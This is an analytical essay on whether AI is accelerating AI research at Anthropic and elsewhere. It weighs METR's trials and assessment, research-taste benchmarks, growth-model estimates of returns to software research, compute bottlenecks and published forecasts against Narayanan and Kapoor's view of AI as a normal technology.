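In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and even afterwards they believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

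AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its results don't show how useful AI is now. Its more lasting effect has been on how researchers treat surveys, because it showed that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

A second trial, which started in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and that 47 new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it. METR had also cut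 the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restrictions. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The trial therefore left out the people and tasks that AI would help most. The 4% is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on programming, but the refusals don't show how large the true effect is.

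### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures come from inside a frontier company, which makes them more relevant but harder for outsiders to check. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The research on GitHub developers found the same eightfold increase in code, but only 30% more software releases.

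Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become. The estimate assumes that research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, and that AI helps only with the code. In a standard economic model, output then rises by the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase in code would mean each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. However, AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain in output falls to about 2.1 times. The model also assumes that people don't waste time on code they barely need. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times, but a colleague at METR objected that this relied too heavily on a single metric.

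Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that relied on an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the misjudgements in METR's own trial.

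Two further tests at Anthropic come closer to research. In the first, Claude is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is impressive, but the goal is fixed and the score is based on running time, so the task is close to ideal for AI.

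The second test measured judgement. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave different Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is useful evidence of improvement, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because it comes only from moments when the researcher went wrong.

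Outside reactions were mixed. *RSI Is the New AGI* collected several from people who thought agents that carry out engineers' requests were far from AI that manages its own improvement. One of them, Mechanize cofounder Matthew Barnett, pointed to shortages of data and computing as obstacles. Others noted that the figures were good marketing for a company that sells a coding agent.

### Tests of research taste

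Many people expected AI to take over coding before other parts of AI research, so researchers have begun to test research taste separately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs with the most secure judgements and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the estimate for a researcher, although 92 pairs leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

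*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave a very different result because it tested a different part of the skill. It measured how well a model designs experiments and learns from them, but not how well it chooses problems. Its eight open-ended tasks were of a kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data for a model. The model under test described each experiment in words to a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote all the experimental code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

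The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same budget and coding model, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

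Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, at about one thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, as expected with so few tasks. The comparison was strict because it set the average of the model's runs against the best of two or more people. The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

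But the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' did not accelerate. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. The models' speed at reaching a given result improved faster than their ability to surpass it. That fits Narayanan's prediction that efficiency would improve first, but it may also be that the last improvements on a task are much harder to find. Jaffe and Sherburn had also designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to verify, so TasteVal provides little evidence about research that lacks those features.

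*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tried to cover the missing part. It gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. An obvious weakness of the method is that a brilliant proposal gets no credit if nobody published anything like it. Still, the result matches TASTE's finding that models are weaker at deciding what to study than at studying it.

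### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important measurement so far is METR's study of progress across Anthropic as a whole. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

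METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

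A company can also speed up by buying more computing power. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident this did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

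The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR's independence and unusual access give its judgement considerable weight, but readers have to take the 80% figure, the part that matters most for premise 2, on trust.

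Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. AI models improve through better methods and through more computing for training. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must have arrived more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra suggests a speedup of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

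This estimate explains how AI could transform a researcher's day but not the company's overall pace. It is fragile, because squaring a number magnifies any error in it. Squaring 2 gives 4, but squaring 1.3, which METR also considered plausible, gives only about 1.7. The staff reports offer limited support, because the developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's finding as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, but this assumes the speed-up will compound.

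### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public statements about this threshold changed quickly.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. The company considered a speedup above 2 times plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks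 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and an early warning is sensible, but the announcement is a company's forecast about itself and adds no new measurement to METR's.

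### How much of the research AI does

A week later, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reported less flattering results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded their output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to judge its own experiments. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks differ from those inside Anthropic, but they resemble the parts of research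 that are harder to verify.

Narayanan's team at Princeton has been preparing a test aimed at that side. It gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem whose solution human researchers have written up but not yet made public, so the agents can't look it up. The people judging the agents' work have thought about the problem for months. The team chose fairly open-ended problems so that the agents would need judgement and creativity. In July, Narayanan hoped to release detailed findings very soon.

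No public measurement shows how much AI research is now done by AI. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and can run a well-defined experiment from start to finish. TasteVal is good evidence, though from only eight tasks, that the best model can also plan a series of experiments as efficiently as an expert when someone else has set the goal. It is plausible that AI has roughly doubled a company's pace, but that claim depends on one index and on a judgement about causes, and the evidence for that judgement is mostly secret. The claim that individual researchers work ten times faster is a further inference from the doubling. AI still does worse than experienced people on the available tests of choosing what to study. So premise 2 is right that automation is partial. Its weakness is that partial automation may be enough to make research several times faster, and AI companies don't have to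 wait for anyone else to adopt it.

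## Whether faster research would become an intelligence explosion

If AI made research five times faster and the pace then held steady, a decade of progress would take two years. But an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising. Each improvement has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. According to premise 3, this won't continue because computing will cost too much or researchers will crowd around the same ideas. Most people who forecast takeoff speed weigh these effects against each other using a model that economists built to study technological progress in general.

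### The growth model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the idea with a toy example. A set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to make the AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, one and a half months and just over one month, and in the toy world progress becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

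The general model replaces papers with research effort. Let A be software efficiency, where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

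When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β (r > 1) and slows if λ is less than β (r < 1).

Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, small differences in r add up:

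| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That is impossible, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. The model can only describe progress before software nears the limit, and nobody knows how long that will take.

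An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because the starting speed matters too. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as well as efficiency. Their median guess is that AI able to do all AI research would at first make progress eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about eleven days. At r = 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement, in about nine months. To rule out a fast takeoff, a sceptic therefore has to argue for a modest initial speedup as well as a low r.

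### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of computing has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have risen about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This is so close to 1 that a small error could change the conclusion. If efficiency had grown 2.2-fold a year, r would be 0.92 and the loop would fizzle.

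Others have looked at different areas of computing. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced one estimate for language models and another for computer vision, which is the recognition of images. Tadepalli's comparison puts them side by side:

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | Several areas of AI and computer science |
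| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Chess programs |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the computing needed to run language models |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant case, but their efficiency is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly efficiency growth from 1.5-fold, for the main training stage of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff, these would put r anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.7. The staff figures are also flawed, because a company's headcount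 includes people who do no research.

Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 shows how much such estimates depend on judgement. They begin with 1.4, from data on computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because the computing available for experiments would stop growing during a software-only explosion. They cut it again to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get a new, larger scale of hardware to explore each year, and finally to 1.2, because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Each step is reasonable, but the evidence for its size is thin. If they had left out the first doubling, the same steps would have ended at 0.6.

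Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise. The published figures don't justify confidence that r is above 1, and they are even weaker evidence that it is below 1.

### More copies or better researchers

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people believe that, and more copies of a mediocre AI may be just as poor a substitute for a better one.

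Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI can do per unit of computing on the research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but research still has to wait for the tasks that people do. If only capability improves, an AI workforce of the same size is spread over more tasks.

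Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. On Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. After subtracting the part of this trend that came from more computing power, the estimated returns on capability are 3.45, well above the required 1, but with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because its estimated returns are only 1.07.

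This weakens premise 2, because in Tadepalli's model people always keep some of the work, and an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that a substantial part of research will stay with people, not only that full automation is far off. The best candidate is choosing what to study, where AI still does worse than experienced researchers. Tadepalli's method would probably miss such a barrier. It assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes a person a long time, but an expert may need only a few minutes to see that a research question is not worth asking.

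Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for almost half of the uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out researchers' need for computing to run experiments and training, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

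### Computing power as a bottleneck

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Further speeding up the accelerated part helps less and less, and the project can never run more than five times faster because the other 20 days remain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In AI research, the slow part could be a decision that only a person can make, or an experiment that occupies a large number of chips for weeks no matter how clever the researchers are.

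Whether a fixed supply of chips would prevent an explosion depends on how well research labour can replace computing. Researchers might need fewer chips if they chose their experiments more carefully or ran them at a smaller scale. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and enough AI researchers could make up for the fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

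Research can still accelerate when labour and computing are complements, but how much depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and computing start out equally important, the ceiling on the speedup is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. This ceiling is about 30 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 2 at 0.5. A computing bottleneck would therefore be much comfort to a safety planner only if the elasticity were low, because it could limit the speedup to a factor of 2 or a factor of 30.

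In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible if r is above 1.

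Their other model gave the opposite result. In it, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

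The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is the quantity they needed to measure for their less optimistic model. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error of that size would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

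Eth and Davidson think researchers could work around a shortage of chips with better algorithms. These would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. They could also shorten training runs, which might otherwise delay each new generation of AI by months. This approach works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but it helps much less if experiments have to grow along with the best models, as Whitfill and Wu's frontier model assumes.

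Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought the computing bottleneck was fairly weak, guessing that having a tenth of the computing would make their progress only 40% slower. But an AI company with thousands of automated researchers would face an extreme version of the shortage they were imagining. Running those AI researchers would also take chips away from experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

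There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and have to wait for bigger data centres to benefit from them. This is a serious problem for an explosion driven by software alone, but less of one for fast progress in general, because companies are unlikely to stop buying chips. Most of these models of an explosion hold the supply of chips fixed to test whether software would be enough on its own, and the people who built them generally expect the supply to keep growing.

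### Published forecasts of the speed

To turn their estimates into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden simulated what would follow if AI could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They put the initial speedup at between 2 and 32 times, and guessed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

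In about 60% of simulations, AI made more than three years of progress at recent rates within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2, an early language model that mostly produced rambling text, and the launch of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden place their view between those of people who dismiss an intelligence explosion and people who expect an extreme one. They think progress can't average 30 times today's pace over a year without a new approach to AI.

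They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little weight on the exact figures. Their guess about ultimate limits is especially uncertain because it depends partly on how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain does. They also start the forecast after AI has taken over all of the research and assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an explosion is from where AI companies stand now.

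The AI Futures Project's forecast for *AI 2027* is more aggressive. The group estimated how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. In its median estimate, an AI far better at research than any person arrives about eight months after a superhuman coder. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, that is six years of progress in eight months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. Much of the difference between the two forecasts comes from estimates of what a superhuman researcher could do. One calculation for *AI 2027* had such an AI speeding up software progress 417-fold, far beyond anything researchers have observed. The group has since published a model that Tadepalli places in the same family as Eth and Davidson's, in which research effort is a single quantity.

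Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiplied three effects. The first is how much efficiency improves in response to research effort, which they set at 1 because both had roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI's capability improves with efficiency, which they put at 6.5 using Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The third is the effect of more capable AI on research productivity, for which there is almost no data. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

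Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies might be by using the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in a survey in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, so each point was worth about 9% in productivity. The survey concerned a different model from the one whose score they used. They also think the staff's figure is too high, which would put the true value even further below 15%. They therefore don't think AI was in a self-sustaining acceleration, although they expect each point to become more valuable as AI takes on more of the research.

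This is compatible with METR's later estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to keep accelerating it by itself. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from being of doubtful help to writing most of Anthropic's code. If the value of a point was rising throughout that period, the average understates its value at the end.

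Some economically minded forecasters reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expect enormous change. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating work across the economy rather than from research. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also called an intelligence explosion implausible, but they expected AI eventually to make the economy double in size every year or two. On this view, the important feedback loop is economic, with AI raising output, which pays for more chips and data. The normal technology view needs both this loop and the research loop to be weak, so evidence that limited computing power holds back AI research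 would support only part of it.

### Gradual progress can be steep

In explaining what limits AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise ideas more than computing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that the number of papers on AI and machine learning has been doubling in less than two years, and ask whether the field's central ideas are changing any faster. The Transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If AI research works the same way, a large increase in papers written by AI could entrench the current approach.

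The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could become a problem. But Chu and Evans studied communities of people competing for one another's attention. A company could order a hundred AI agents to pursue a hundred unpopular ideas and compare the results by experiment rather than by citations. The finding would apply better to AI agents if copies of the same AI tended to have the same ideas, which is plausible but can't be established from citation data.

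Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that weak hardware once held back neural networks, that newer methods that let a model compute for longer before answering are expensive, and that companies now share less of their research. This secrecy should slow the field as a whole, but it does less to slow a company that already has thousands of AI researchers working with its own unpublished results.

The growth model is compatible with the gradual automation described in premise 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before, so an observer would see steady improvement, but the doubling time still falls from six months to two. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that automation will be gradual but wrong about how much time it leaves institutions to adapt. Gradual automation would give institutions decades only if the limits were also strong, and Narayanan and Kapoor have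 not tried to estimate how strong they are.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a middle position in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to building their successors and expects this to cause destabilising changes within a few years. But he argues that a runaway loop would have to be closed (models can keep improving themselves), self-amplifying (each model brings a bigger improvement than the last) and free of efficiency losses. He expects friction to keep these conditions from being met and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

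Much of that friction comes from the complexity of training a leading model. An AI agent can work to lower a single error score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. There was an earlier wave of excitement about automatically designed models when Lambert was a doctoral student, but it never changed researchers' jobs. Companies also have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert doubts that they will leave those decisions to AI.

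Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model are also likely to propose similar solutions. λ measures this duplication, and Davidson and Houlden already assume that it is severe. In their model, employing 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times faster. Making each researcher think 30 times faster adds a further factor of 5.5, because one fast mind doesn't duplicate its own work. Lambert's argument about managing agents doesn't address that advantage, and it depends on AI not learning to manage them itself.

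Lambert is more persuasive about the kind of progress that AI will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing AI development into parts. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI also began to speed up the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast.

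Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" very likely. Like Narayanan, they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. The acceleration could also stay narrow, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics and much slower ones in messier work. Early evidence will be hard to interpret, because a spurt and an explosion would look the same until AI had exhausted the easy parts of the research. The most useful thing AI companies could publish is therefore a breakdown of which parts of their research AI is speeding up, including whether the slowest parts have begun to speed up.

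## Whether greater capability would bring power over the world

According to premise 4, even if AI research keeps accelerating and produces systems that outperform people on almost any test, those systems would not automatically have power. Narayanan and Kapoor base this premise on an account of what made people powerful and on the claim that many important tasks leave little room to improve on human performance.

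### Tools as the source of human power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank animals, people and AI on a single scale, as people who expect an intelligence explosion often do. They also think intelligence is the wrong quantity to look at. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to change the planet's climate. In that sense, they argue, modern people are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

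Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. Narayanan now describes this as a race that people can win. The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with him, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, takes its title from this argument.

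"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that chess is an exception, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. It attributes this to speed, which it argues matters in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

The AI Futures Project answers the point about measurement with a parody, a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same arguments to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human. The parody argues that size has no single dimension, since a very long, thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another. It also suggests that machines may only ever add to human size, because a person standing on a train is taller than the train. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was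 certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, though it may be pointless to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

The parody refutes the argument that superintelligence is too vague to discuss, because a loose concept can still describe a very large difference. It is less effective against the argument about power, since Narayanan and Kapoor can drop the word "intelligence" and still ask what a system can do in the world.

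Chess is a bigger problem for "AI as Normal Technology". Someone who can consult an AI can always copy its answer, so a person with AI need never do worse than the AI alone. Comparing the two therefore favours people even where the person contributes nothing. A minister who approves every plan an AI proposes counts as a person acting with AI's help, even though the AI is making the decisions.

### Irreducible error

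Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They think people already perform close to the limit this sets.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what this means. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is:

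p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Almost all of the second forecaster's error comes from chance, and knowing the true probability would improve the score by only 0.01.

However, a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot. If a betting market prices that event at 60%, someone who knows the true probability is 70% can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of 17%. Over many such bets, a slightly better forecaster could become very rich. So even if people are near the limit of accuracy in a field, an AI that gets a little closer could gain money and influence.

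The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate may seem 70% likely to win to someone who follows the national polls and 90% likely to someone who has also read every local newspaper. A machine that reads far more might remove some of the error that a person can't remove in a week.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. There is no single human level, since the best person in a village is usually worse than the best in a city. The best known forecasting has also kept improving past apparent limits. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be at the ceiling. The political scientist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better, and later researchers improved on individuals with teams and statistical weighting. The group still thinks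 forecasting is a well-chosen example, because people may be nearer the limit there than in most fields.

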